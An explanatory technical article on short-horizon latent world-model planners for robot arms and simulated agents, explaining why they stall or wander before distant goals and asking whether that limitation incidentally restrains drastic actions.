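# Short-horizon latent planners that stall before distant goals, and whether stalling limits drastic behavior

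## How a robot plans toward a goal image

Some robots choose their movements by predicting the results. A neural network called an encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the predictor, estimates how the latent state would change if the robot made a given movement. Together, the two networks form a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a given state and action. A person sets the task by supplying a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns this image into a latent state too, and a search program looks for the movements whose predicted latent state is closest to it.

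Planners of this kind usually look only a few steps ahead and do well on nearby goals. When the goal is far away, the robot often stalls, staying nearly still short of the goal, or it wanders or oscillates. People get around this by supplying intermediate targets, called subgoals. Engineers treat the behavior as a defect, but it also raises the question of whether getting stuck on distant goals keeps a planner safe.

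Drastic actions are large, harmful or hard-to-reverse steps taken to reach a goal, such as forcing or removing an obstacle. A robot that cannot plan enough steps to get around an obstacle may also be unable to plan the steps that would remove it. If so, its short planning horizon acts as an unintended safeguard. Whether this is true depends on what the planner computes and what it leaves out.

### One planning cycle

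In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a planner for a robot arm that shows the cycle in a simple form. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design in which the network predicts latent states instead of generating images. The team, mostly at Meta, first trained a video encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a Franka Panda, a table-top research arm with a two-finger gripper. The team used no labels for the task or for success. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, with AC for "action-conditioned".

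One cycle runs as follows.

1. **Encode.** The encoder converts the current camera frame and the goal image into latent states. In V-JEPA 2-AC each is a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, about 360,000 numbers in all.
2. **Sample.** The search program draws many candidate action sequences at random. A single action is a small displacement of the gripper, together with a change in how far it is open.
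3. **Roll out.** For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent state after the first action, takes its own output as the next input, and continues to the end of the sequence. The number of steps it covers before the program scores the plan is the planning horizon.
4. **Score.** The program measures the latent distance, which is the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoded goal.
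5. **Refit.** It keeps the candidates with the smallest distances and draws new ones around them. After several rounds it settles on one sequence.
6. **Execute and replan.** The arm performs the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

V-JEPA 2-AC scores a plan with this formula:

E(a; s, z, g) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − g ‖₁

Here *a* is the candidate action sequence, *s* the current position, orientation and opening of the gripper, *z* the encoded current frame and *g* the encoded goal. *P* is the predicted latent state after the last action. The bars with the small 1 denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries of *P* and *g*. The planner looks for the *a* that makes E smallest. Other planners use the L2 distance, which squares the differences. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *What Drives Success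 in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and found that L2 generally gave better results.

The score E used by the planners described here has no term for force, damage or reversibility, and two routes to the same predicted final state get the same score however different they are on the way. If such a planner avoids drastic actions, the reason must lie outside the formula, in the movements the search is allowed to try, the world model's training data, or the horizon. Terver and colleagues stress that the cost function is separate from the learned dynamics, so a person could add a penalty for harm without retraining anything.

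### The search and the replanning

Steps 2 to 5 make up the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search that samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. In the version that Terver and colleagues write out, the search begins with a bell curve for every number in every action, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each round draws N sequences from the current curves, rolls them out and scores them. The K sequences with the lowest cost are the "elites". Their average becomes the new mean μ and their spread the new standard deviation σ:

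μ = (1/K) Σ aₖ  and  σ = √[ Σ (aₖ − μ)² / (K − 1) ]

The curves narrow round by round around cheap plans, and the last mean is the plan the robot uses.

CEM uses only the scores, so it works even where the cost changes irregularly. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that it can settle on a suboptimal plan when the cost landscape is uneven, and that it becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows.

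Step 6 is model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot plans a short action sequence, executes its first part, observes, and plans again. Each new plan starts from a real image, so errors in earlier predictions do not carry over. MPC also lets a robot with a very short planning horizon travel a long way, provided every short plan brings it closer to the goal by the planner's own measure. Tasks differ a good deal in whether they meet this condition.

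### V-JEPA 2-AC with supplied subgoals

For its robot trials, the Meta team set the planning horizon to 1, which meant the planner scored only the result of a single action. CEM drew 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, so the predictor evaluated 8,000 next states before each action. This took about 16 seconds on one graphics card. According to Terver and colleagues, the planner optimized only four numbers per action, three for the gripper's displacement and one for its opening, and did not optimize the gripper's orientation.

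The team also limited each action to about 13 cm of gripper movement. They did this for accuracy, because larger moves were unusual in the training data. The cap is also relevant to safety, because it limits the size of any single movement regardless of the planning horizon.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two labs, neither of which appears in the training data, with one uncalibrated camera. The camera's position affected the results, and they tried several by hand before finding one that worked throughout. In the simplest task, the system had to move the gripper to the place shown in a single goal image, and it succeeded in every trial. In three of these trials that the team plotted, the gripper ended less than 4 cm from its target and the error fell at every step.

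For one of these runs, they also mapped E over a range of sideways movements. The map was fairly smooth, with its lowest point in the right direction but at about half the correct distance. This undershoot does little harm when the robot replans after every action, because the next action can cover the rest. Planning one step ahead is enough for a task like reaching.

Handling objects was harder. Given one goal image, the arm grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When it started with either object already in its grip, also given one goal image, it moved the object to the right place in 75% of trials. In pick-and-place, where the arm has to grasp the object, carry it and set it down, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, an existing robot policy that the team fine-tuned on the same robot dataset for comparison, succeeded in 15% and 10%. These figures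 are coarse because each averages two labs with ten trials per lab. That may be why the arm had a lower success rate at grasping the box than at pick-and-place with it, which includes a grasp.

The pick-and-place results depended on two subgoal images that people supplied in addition to the final goal image. The first subgoal showed the object in the gripper, the second showed it near its destination, and the final image showed it in place. The planner worked toward the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final one for 4. It followed this fixed schedule whether or not the gripper had grasped the object.

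The planner achieved the 80% and 65% results after people had split the task into three short steps and put them in order. The people who made the goal images supplied the knowledge that the robot must grasp a cup before carrying it.

Assran and colleagues are open about this limit and give two reasons why a longer horizon is difficult:

- Prediction errors accumulate, because the predictor works from its own earlier outputs.
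- The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten options per step, one step allows ten plans and eighteen steps allow a billion billion.

They add that long horizons are nonetheless necessary for "non-greedy" tasks, such as pick-and-place without subgoal images. A greedy planner picks whatever brings the largest immediate gain, so it has trouble when a necessary step brings no gain at first, as when the gripper must reach the cup before moving it.

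Computing time is another obstacle. An 18-action pick-and-place takes nearly five minutes to plan at 16 seconds per action. In the team's comparison, planning with Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video, took four minutes per action and over an hour for a full pick-and-place, even with a tenth as many candidates per round.

When Terver and colleagues tried to reproduce the results, they found a bug in the training code meant to keep predictions accurate over two steps. The bug gave the predictor the wrong target, so it learned to repeat its own earlier prediction. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, and on their own recordings of a Franka arm, the corrected versions planned much better than the published one. The original success rates may therefore understate what the design can do on short tasks.

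### DINO-WM, the earlier system

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already combined a frozen encoder with CEM and MPC in *DINO-WM*. Their encoder, DINOv2, is a general-purpose image model that describes an image as a 14 × 14 grid of patches with 384 numbers each. They trained a predictor of about 19 million parameters on top of it, using recorded trajectories without rewards. The planner minimizes the squared latent distance between the last predicted state and the goal.

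In most of the tasks, each prediction covers five steps of the simulated environment, because images one step apart are often too similar to learn much from. This setting is called the frameskip, and it is easy to overlook when comparing papers. With a frameskip of five, a horizon of five predictions covers 25 environment steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on six simulated tasks. Four have a success rate, measured over 50 pairs of start and goal:

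- In Maze, a ball with inertia has to reach a point in a maze. DINO-WM succeeded in 98% of trials.
- In Wall, an agent has to pass through a door from one room to another (96%).
- In Reach, a two-joint arm has to match a whole pose and not only the position of its tip (92%).
- In Push-T, a small pusher has to bring a T-shaped block and itself into a target position (90%).

The other two tasks, moving a rope and gathering about a hundred particles into a square, are scored by a distance measure instead. DINO-WM beat the competing world models on both. DreamerV3, an established world model that the team retrained without its usual reward signal, scored 100% on Maze and Wall, slightly better than DINO-WM, but only 30% on Push-T.

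In the same experiments, when the robot carried out a single CEM plan to the end without replanning, DINO-WM succeeded in 80% of Maze trials, 74% of Wall trials and 86% of Push-T trials. Replanning raised the success rate by a large amount in Maze and Wall, the two navigation tasks, and by a small amount in Push-T.

Two later teams reused DINO-WM's search settings with small changes. Both drew 300 candidates per round and ran up to 30 rounds. Maes and colleagues planned five predictions ahead (25 environment steps), and Terver and colleagues planned six (30 steps). The search is slow even with fewer candidates and rounds. Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds to produce one plan in a timing test with 100 candidates and 10 rounds.

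Terver and colleagues report lower success rates for DINO-WM in newer tests, with 82% on Maze, 64% on Wall and 66% on Push-T. They averaged over three training runs and the last ten rounds of training in each. On these tasks they executed one plan without replanning, so the fair comparison is with the original single-plan figures. The new Maze result is close to the original, but the Wall and Push-T results are 10 and 20 percentage points lower, respectively.

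For distant goals, the choice of test targets matters more. In Push-T, Zhou and colleagues picked only configurations that the pusher could reach within 25 steps, so the 90% result applies to nearby goals. As future work, they proposed a hierarchy with high-level planning above low-level control.

### PLDM and LeWorldModel

PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model) is one of two smaller systems that appear in many later experiments. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Its encoder and predictor are trained together on recorded trajectories without rewards. Its planner sums the latent distance over all predicted steps instead of using only the last, searches with MPPI, a close relative of CEM, and by default replans after every action.

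LeWorldModel (LeWM), from Maes and colleagues, also learns both parts together from camera images. It has only 15 million parameters and uses two training terms, one for accurate prediction and one that stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and completes a plan in under a second, but Maes and colleagues say that planning "remains restricted to short horizons".

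### Planning horizon, goal offset and episode length

Papers on these planners report several lengths in steps that are easy to confuse. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead the planner predicts before it scores a plan. The goal offset is how many steps separate the start from the goal in a recorded trajectory. Researchers often use one frame of a recording as the start and a later frame as the goal, so they know the goal is reachable. The episode length is the number of actions the robot may take before the trial counts as a failure.

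The table gives these lengths for four tests, along with the number of steps the robot executes before it plans again. All are in environment steps except those for V-JEPA 2-AC, where one step is one arm action.

| Test | Planning horizon | Executed before replanning | Goal offset | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM on Two-Room, Cube and Reacher (Maes and colleagues) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
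| Push-T (Terver and colleagues) | 30 | 30 | within the horizon | 30 |
| Metaworld (Terver and colleagues) | 30 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC pick-and-place (Assran and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | no recorded trajectory | 18 |

In the first row, the goal offset equals the planning horizon, so a single plan can in principle reach the goal, and the episode leaves room for a second plan if the first one misses. In the second row, Terver and colleagues deliberately chose Push-T goals within the horizon because the task otherwise "is not well solved with our planners". A high score on either test is little evidence of how a planner will perform when the goal is two or four times as far away.

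The planning horizon stays the same however long an episode lasts. In the Two-Rooms task of Sobal and colleagues, the agent has 200 steps to get through a door to a point in the other room. PLDM replans at every step, so it can make up to 200 plans, but the last extends no further ahead than the first. Extra time therefore helps a robot that is making slow progress but not one that has stalled. The failure rate alone doesn't show whether a robot was slow or stalled, so a short episode can make a slow robot appear stalled.

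Metaworld, a set of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm, is the exception in the table. Terver and colleagues describe its tasks as needing at least 60 actions, twice the planning horizon, so no single plan can finish one. On its reaching task, DINO-WM still succeeded in 45% of trials and the team's best model in 58%. They attribute this to a smooth cost landscape that lets the arm reach the goal greedily, with each plan ending a little closer than the one before. The planner can therefore reach some goals beyond its horizon, but it has difficulty when the route to the goal first increases the latent distance to it.

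## Why a short-horizon planner stalls before a distant goal

If a planner's few predicted steps cover only the part of a route where the latent distance rises, staying put scores better than setting out. Researchers have identified this and three other causes of failure on distant goals, and one failed run can involve several:

- The route needs a detour, a stretch that temporarily increases the distance to the goal.
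- Far from the goal, the latent distance hardly differs between good and bad moves, so it gives no direction.
- The latent distance depends more on the robot's arm than on the object the arm should move.
- The search misses good plans, or the world model predicts their results wrongly.

As long as the planning horizon stays short, a perfect world model and a perfect search would remove only the search and prediction errors.

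### Detours

In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved that a planner can stall even if its world model makes no errors and its search always finds the best plan. In their example, a robot moves along a parabolic track where every state is a point (s, s²). The goal is at s = 2, the point (2, 4). Each action raises s by any amount from 0 to 1/8. The planner looks five actions ahead, so one plan can raise s by at most 5/8.

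The task could hardly be easier, since the robot only has to keep raising s. But the planner scores a plan by the squared straight-line distance from its end point to the goal:

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

This distance does not fall steadily along the track.

| s | Point on the track | D(s) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | (−1.5, 2.25) | 15.3 |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 18.0 |
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.25) | 20.3 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 20.0 |
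| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 16.3 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 10.0 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts at s = −1. Moving to s = −0.5 is progress along the track, but it raises the score from 18 to about 20.3. At s = −0.375, the farthest point one plan can reach, the score is about 20.5. Every plan that moves the robot scores worse than the plan of five zero actions, so the planner keeps the robot still. Replanning corrects many other errors but doesn't help here, because the state hasn't changed and the planner makes the same choice. Liu and colleagues show that the same happens from every start between s = −1.5 and s = −1.

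A longer planning horizon would free the robot only if it covered the whole detour. From s = −1, the score doesn't drop below 18 again until about s = 0.32, which takes 11 actions to reach. From s = −1.5, the detour takes 17 actions.

The robot still stalls when Liu and colleagues also allow actions that lower s, so it does not stall only because it cannot back up. It backs up to about s = −1.71, where the score is 14.9, and stays there. This improves its score but lengthens its remaining route. If the planner instead aims at six points along the track, one after another, the robot reaches the goal with the same actions and the same search.

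The track is an artificial case, but detours are common in ordinary test tasks. Liu and colleagues examined successful runs in which the planner had nearer targets to aim at. They counted a detour whenever the robot's physical error rose clearly above its previous lowest value. All 89 successes on Push-T included one, as did 94 of 97 on Reacher, 44 of 60 on Two-Room and 39 of 59 on Cube, a task in which an arm moves a cube. A detour in a successful run doesn't prove that the task requires one. On Push-T, though, the pusher often has to go around the block before it can push it the right way.

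He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, state the general condition. It applies to a flat planner, which searches over basic actions at a single time scale. The planner has a perfect world model, an exact search and a planning horizon of H steps, and it stays where it is when nothing scores better. There are finitely many states it can reach. Under these assumptions:

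- If the planner comes to a state, other than the goal, from which no state within H steps is closer to the goal, it never leaves.
- If it never comes to such a state, it reaches the goal.

The planner always moves to the state closest to the goal among those it can reach within H steps. If that is its current state, it stays there forever. If it never stalls before the goal, every move brings it closer, and because there are finitely many states, it eventually reaches the goal.

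A state that traps the planner in this way is a local minimum. Whether a state is a local minimum depends on both the score and the planning horizon, because a planner with a longer horizon can sometimes reach a state closer to the goal.

The necessary horizon can be very long even when the goal looks close. He and colleagues construct a path of general length on which the robot can move only to a neighboring position. In the 100-step case, the positions run from 0 to 99, and one more step from position 99 leads to the goal at −1. At position 0 the robot is a distance of 1 from the goal, as if the goal were directly behind a long wall, but the only route leads away from the goal until the last step. A planner with a horizon of 99 steps that starts at position 0 stays there.

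He and colleagues also built a physical test of this kind, with a cup in front of a closed drawer. The arm has to move the cup aside before it can open the drawer, and V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 3 of 20 trials.

### The same problem in earlier robotics

Roboticists encountered local minima long before anyone planned with learned world models. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) proposed steering robots with an artificial potential field. The goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the robot follows the combined force like a ball rolling downhill. Engineers had left collision avoidance to slow, high-level planning. Khatib's method moved part of it to fast, low-level control so that robots could react in real time.

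The robot never computes a route, so it can come to rest wherever attraction and repulsion cancel out. The standard example is a U-shaped obstacle between the robot and the goal. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) argued from a mathematical analysis that the method's main problems are inherent in its principle, so better tuning would not remove them.

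Other researchers solved the problem by replacing the field. In 1992 Rimon and Koditschek published the navigation function, which assigns a score to every point in the free space around the obstacles and has its only minimum at the goal. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions*, Kim and Khosla used harmonic functions for the same purpose. The value of a harmonic function at any point equals the average of the values around it. A local minimum would have to be lower than the values around it, so a harmonic function cannot have one in open space.

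Both solutions require a map of the obstacles, which a planner working from camera images lacks. Its latent distance also has no term for obstacles, so walls affect its plans only through the world model, which may predict that moving into a wall will not change the robot's position. Planning several steps ahead carries the newer planners past small bumps in the score that would stop a robot following the local slope, but they can still fail for the same reason as Khatib's robots. Rimon and Koditschek solved that earlier problem by changing the score to remove its local minima, and they did not need a more accurate model of how the robot moves.

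### Loss of direction far from the goal

A detour gives the planner a clear signal in the wrong direction, but often the planner stalls because the signal is too weak. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far away a target can be before the score stops separating good actions from bad ones.

They used the Metaworld tasks and counted in control steps of two simulator actions each. Their test works on recordings, without letting the planner control the arm:

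1. Choose a moment in a successful demonstration by a scripted expert, and take the expert's next five control steps as one candidate plan.
2. Add 100 random plans of the same length.
3. Have the world model predict the latent states that each plan would produce.
4. Score each plan by how close its predicted states come to the image recorded L steps later in the demonstration.
5. Calculate the percentage of random plans that score better than the expert's.

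The score is

J(a) = min over k ≤ K of [ 1 − cos( ẑₖ(a), z_L ) ]

where ẑₖ(a) is the latent state predicted after k steps of plan *a*, z_L is the encoded target image and K is the planning horizon. The cosine compares the directions of the two latent states, so J is 0 when they match. If the world model and the score gave no useful information, about 50% of the random plans would beat the expert's. Alrasheed and colleagues count the ranking as reliable when at most 10% do, and they call the largest L that passes the "plannable range".

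With a planning horizon of five steps, the plannable range was between 5 and 10 control steps for all five image encoders tested. The expert needs 16 to 53 control steps to finish the tasks, typically about 33. The plannable ranges are averages over four door and drawer tasks. Measured separately, 6 of the 16 tasks in the main evaluation passed at 20 steps, the largest distance tested, so the limit varies a good deal between tasks.

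The planning horizon had the largest effect. The table below gives the percentage of random plans that beat the expert's when the encoder was V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2's encoder.

| Planning horizon | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.51 | 5.16 | 32.90 |
| 10 steps | 0.45 | 0.00 | 15.71 |
| 20 steps | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

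Every row uses the same predictor. When it predicted 20 steps ahead, the expert's plan beat all 100 random plans, so its predictions were still informative at that distance. But random plans are easy to beat. When the expert's plan was compared with noisy copies of itself, about 12% of the copies did better at 20 steps, which narrowly misses the threshold.

When the target is far away, five-step plans all end at nearly the same distance from it, so the good ones no longer stand out. For a target 5 steps away, the best random plan scored 40% lower than the average random plan, but for a target 20 steps away, the difference was only 7%. Detours alone do not explain this result, because Alrasheed and colleagues found that the latent distance to the target falls almost steadily along the demonstrations. On one task, closing a drawer, about 75% of the random plans scored better than the expert's.

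The team then tried to improve the planner while keeping the horizon at five steps. A predictor 81 times as large made better predictions but did not extend the plannable range. Training the predictor on five-step sequences instead of single steps extended the range from 5 to 10, but longer sequences did not extend it further. On three tasks where the planner always failed, a search with ten times as many candidates still failed in all 60 episodes.

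### Perfect predictions from a simulator

The strongest evidence in *The Planning Limits* comes from an experiment without a learned model. Alrasheed and colleagues let the planner try each candidate plan in the real simulator, record the result and restore the starting state, so its predictions were exact. The planner scored each plan by the true distance of the hand, the gripper opening and the object from their target values, so image encoding did not affect the scores. The planning horizon remained five control steps. The target moved along an expert demonstration, always a fixed number of steps ahead of the robot.

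| Source of predictions | Success with target 5 steps ahead | Success with target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | 76% | 40% |
| Real simulator | 92% | 41% |

Exact prediction raised the success rate by 16 percentage points with the nearer target but made almost no difference with the farther one. The comparison between rows is rough because the two planners used different scores, but this doesn't affect the drop within the simulator row. Across 320 pairs of episodes, switching to the nearer target turned 165 failures into successes and no successes into failures.

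This experiment rules out prediction error as the main reason for the drop, but it doesn't show which remaining cause is responsible. In a pick-and-place task, for example, the hand must first go to the object, which may be a detour. The score also weights the hand's distance and the object's equally, so a plan can score well by moving only the hand.

The evidence for real robots is only indirect. Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the ranking test on 2,958 recordings of a WidowX arm and found plannable ranges of zero to five recorded frames. V-JEPA 2-AC ranked the recorded actions well when the target was one frame ahead, but its ranking was close to chance when the target was ten frames ahead. The recordings differ from the model's training data, which may explain part of this weakness.

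### What latent distance measures

The ranking test tests the world model and the score together. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined the score alone, using the Two-Room task and a published reproduction of LeWM. This model reached 94% of goals at a goal offset of 25 steps and 26% at 100 steps.

Singh encoded images of the agent at known positions and, for 7,140 pairs of images, compared the latent distance with the true distance between the positions.

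| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Most of the increase in latent distance occurs within the first 40 units. Latent distance is nearly flat from about 80 units and falls slightly beyond about 120. A plan that takes the agent farther from a distant goal can therefore score better than one that brings it closer. Consistent with this, the planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140.

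The wall between the two rooms also distorts the latent distance. Singh compared pairs of positions in the same room with pairs on opposite sides of the wall at the same straight-line distance. The pairs across the wall take longer to travel between, but their latent distance was on average 4% smaller.

The world model was much more accurate than its planner's results suggest. Singh ran the predictor 75 steps ahead on recorded actions, three times the planner's horizon, and its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. A linear formula also recovered the agent's position from the 192 numbers in the latent state, with a mean error of 1.7 units. The planner could not use this information because its score adds up the differences in all 192 numbers. When Singh replaced the score and left the networks unchanged, success at the 100-step offset rose from 26% to as much as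 98%.

Singh found the same flattening in the weights that the original LeWM team released. But in two other checkpoints of the model, latent distance kept rising with true distance, and these checkpoints reached 66% and 80% of the goals at an offset of 100. Flattening is therefore not inevitable, at least in a simple environment. Singh could not determine its cause, because these checkpoints differed from the others in several training settings and there was only one training run for each.

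Singh also reports that models with less accurate predictions succeeded more often on distant goals. The published figures support this only in part. The model with the largest one-step error (0.829) did best, reaching 80% of the goals. But the most accurate model (0.116) reached 26%, while the original team's model, whose error was in between (0.410), reached only 14%. With only three error figures, the safest conclusion is that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model plans over a hundred steps.

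### Testing direction across encoders

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested whether the loss of direction is a peculiarity of one model. They linked recorded images into a graph in which neighboring images are about five environment steps apart. One such link is a "hop". They then took a state *h* hops from a goal and two of its neighbors, one of which is truly closer to the goal. The ranking accuracy is the probability that the latent distance orders the two correctly:

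ρ(h) = Pr[ ‖z_u − z_g‖² < ‖z_u′ − z_g‖² ]

Here z_g is the encoded goal, z_u is the latent state of the neighbor that is truly closer to the goal, and z_u′ is the latent state of the other neighbor. A value of 1 means the latent distance always identifies the closer neighbor, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In the navigation tasks, LeWM's accuracy was close to 1 at one hop and between 0.50 and 0.59 at six hops. The distant goals the team tested on PointMaze-Medium, a simulated maze, were typically 34 hops away.

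Sakib and colleagues then compared six ways of representing an image on the same frames. One was the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32, with no neural network. The others included DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM. At six hops, accuracy for all six was between 0.52 and 0.65 in PointMaze-Medium and between 0.50 and 0.57 in Two-Room. Longer training hardly helped, as LeWM's accuracy at six hops rose only from 0.55 to 0.57 over ten rounds of training on a larger maze.

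To rule out the graph as the cause, the team ran a second test on recorded trajectories. They checked whether the state five environment steps later in a recording had a smaller latent distance to a future goal than the state five steps earlier. In PointMaze-Medium, the later state was closer 98% of the time when the goal was 15 steps away, 66% at 30 steps and 32% at 50. At 50 steps, the earlier state usually had the smaller latent distance, which resembles the reversal that Singh measured.

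Sakib and colleagues conclude that the short range is inherent in comparing two whole images when walls and corridors lie between the places they show. The raw-pixel result is good evidence that the encoders do not cause the problem. "Inherent" may be too strong, because two of Singh's four models reached most of their distant goals in Two-Room with the ordinary latent distance.

A robot that loses direction can wander instead of standing still, and wandering is slow. Sakib and colleagues prove that if each decision brings the robot closer on average, the expected time to reach the goal grows in proportion to the distance. Without that progress, the robot's path resembles a random walk, and the time grows with the square of the distance. A goal ten times as far away then takes about a hundred times as long, so extra time helps little.

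### The arm outweighs the object

In Push-T, latent distance ranks progress toward the goal fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.91 at one hop and 0.74 at six. Yet Sakib and colleagues found that LeWM reached only 5% of goals at an offset of 150 steps. When they checked the position of the T-shaped block alone, latent distance ordered its progress correctly just 54% of the time. Most of the overall accuracy came from the pusher, whose movements change more of the image.

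The team measured this imbalance on nine Metaworld tasks in which an arm must move an object. They placed the arm and the object independently and compared a 5 cm error in the hand's position, relative to the goal image, with the largest error in the object's position that still counts as success. With the planner that Terver and colleagues released, the hand's error added 2.6 to 14 times as much to the score as the object's error. For raw pixels, the factor was 6 to 35. Image patches showing the robot covered about half the picture but contributed 72% to 79% of the squared latent distance.

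A planner with this score can do well by copying the arm's pose from the goal image and leaving the object where it is. To test whether this happens even with exact predictions, Sakib and colleagues ran every candidate plan in a copy of the simulator and encoded the final frame. The planner succeeded in 0 of 72 episodes across six object tasks with 12 episodes each, including opening a drawer and pressing a button. It succeeded in nearly every episode of a task that requires only moving the arm, and in every episode of closing a drawer.

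A linear formula applied to the same latent states located the object to within the tolerance for success. As in Singh's experiments, the encoder had kept the necessary information, but the distance between latent states gave it too little weight.

The planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes when it aimed at images 20 steps ahead in a demonstration instead of at the final image. The arm still counted for most of the score, but the arm and the object move together in a demonstration, so an arm that closely follows the demonstrated poses tends to move the object too. The images came from demonstrations of the test episodes themselves, so this result is an upper limit on how well the planner can do with nearer targets.

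### Search and prediction errors

So far the search has been exact or nearly so. CEM is neither, since it relies on some of its sampled plans scoring better than the rest. He and colleagues analyze what happens when the score gives a signal only near the best plan and is flat elsewhere. They find that the search stops improving when a plan contains more than about

d = ρ² / (2σ²)

numbers. Here ρ is how far from the best plan the signal extends, and σ is the spread of the sampled plans. The formula assumes that the search starts with an error of about σ in each number. If ρ is six times σ, for instance, the limit is 18. Five actions of three numbers each stay below it and ten actions exceed it. Far above the limit, almost every sample lands on the flat part, and CEM picks its elites at random. Lengthening the planning horizon adds numbers to the plan, so it can cure a stall caused by the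 score and at the same time make the search harder.

More searching with a short horizon helps little. When Liu and colleagues used CEM to plan five actions toward the final goal, increasing the refinement rounds from 1 to 30 raised success from 1.6% to 2.3% on Push-T, from 0% to 1.6% on Two-Room and from 16.4% to 25.8% on Reacher. Sakib and colleagues doubled LeWM's planning horizon and more than tripled the number of samples. Success rose from 13% to 28% on PointMaze-Medium at an offset of 200 steps, but from 31% to 77% on Two-Room at an offset of 75 steps. A larger search can evidently be enough when the longer horizon covers most of the route.

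Prediction errors matter in three ways. First, they bias the search, because a planner that picks the best-looking of many plans tends to pick one whose results the model overestimates. He et al. show that this bias is at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, where σ is now the typical error in a score and N is the number of plans. With 300 plans, the chosen plan's score is therefore too high by at most about 3.4 times the typical error, on average.

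Prediction errors also matter more when plans have nearly equal scores. Liu and colleagues show that an error changes the order of two plans only if it is larger than the gap between their true scores. These gaps shrink as the goal gets farther away, so a predictor that is accurate enough for a nearby goal may be too inaccurate for a distant one, even though its errors are the same size.

Finally, some of the predictions themselves are inaccurate, especially when the robot touches something. Sakib and colleagues trained a replacement score that first rewards bringing the hand to the object and then moving the object to its target. Using this score with exact simulator predictions, the planner solved 68% of the object episodes. With the learned predictor, success fell to nearly zero because the predicted latent states did not capture contact precisely enough.

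Alrasheed and colleagues compared planning with a learned world model and planning with the simulator on eight Metaworld tasks with targets 20 control steps ahead. Extending the planning horizon from 5 to 20 steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model, and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. Prediction errors may partly explain the 18-point gap at the longer horizon, although the two planners again used different scores. Even with the simulator, the planner failed 45% of the time, and better prediction could not have prevented those failures.

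A more accurate world model would thus help with grasping and other contact, and it would make longer plans more reliable. It would not get a robot moving again if the robot stalled because of its score, since that stall persists even when the predictions are exact. In several of these experiments, researchers got a stalled planner to its goal by changing the target, the score or the planning horizon, without changing the world model.

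## What the robot does when it fails to reach the goal

The robot's behavior depends on why it fails. It should stand still if the route begins with a detour longer than the planning horizon, and wander if the score gives no direction. Researchers have observed both, and in one simulated task most failed runs ended farther from the goal than they began.

### How often a failed run ends in a stall

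The most detailed counts come from Liu and colleagues, who define a stall by how little changes during the last ten decisions of a failed run. A decision is one round of planning together with the actions the robot then executes. The run counts as a stall if the coordinates that determine success stay within a quarter of the success threshold of their values at the start of those ten decisions. The permitted movement differs between tasks:

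- On Cube, the cube may move up to 1 cm. The arm's own movement does not count.
- On Push-T, the pusher and the block together may move up to 5 units, and the block may turn up to 5 degrees.
- On Two-Room, the agent may move up to 4 units.
- On Reacher, each joint may turn up to 0.0125 radians, or about 0.7 degrees.

The table compares two CEM planners that use the same trained LeWM networks and aim for a final goal image 100 to 150 actions away. The first is a simple planner that plans five actions ahead and executes all five before it replans. The second is LeWM's own planner, which plans 25 actions ahead and executes all 25. Each planner made 128 attempts per task. The table also shows how many successful runs included a detour, defined as a rise in physical error of at least half the success threshold above its previous lowest value.

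| Task | Five-action planner: stalls among failures | Five-action planner: detours among successes | LeWM's planner: stalls among failures | LeWM's planner: detours among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 119 of 119 | 3 of 8 | 43 of 108 | 2 of 19 |
| Push-T | 100 of 125 | 1 of 3 | 34 of 119 | 8 of 9 |
| Two-Room | 42 of 126 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 106 | 15 of 22 |
| Reacher | 0 of 95 | 17 of 33 | 0 of 43 | 74 of 85 |

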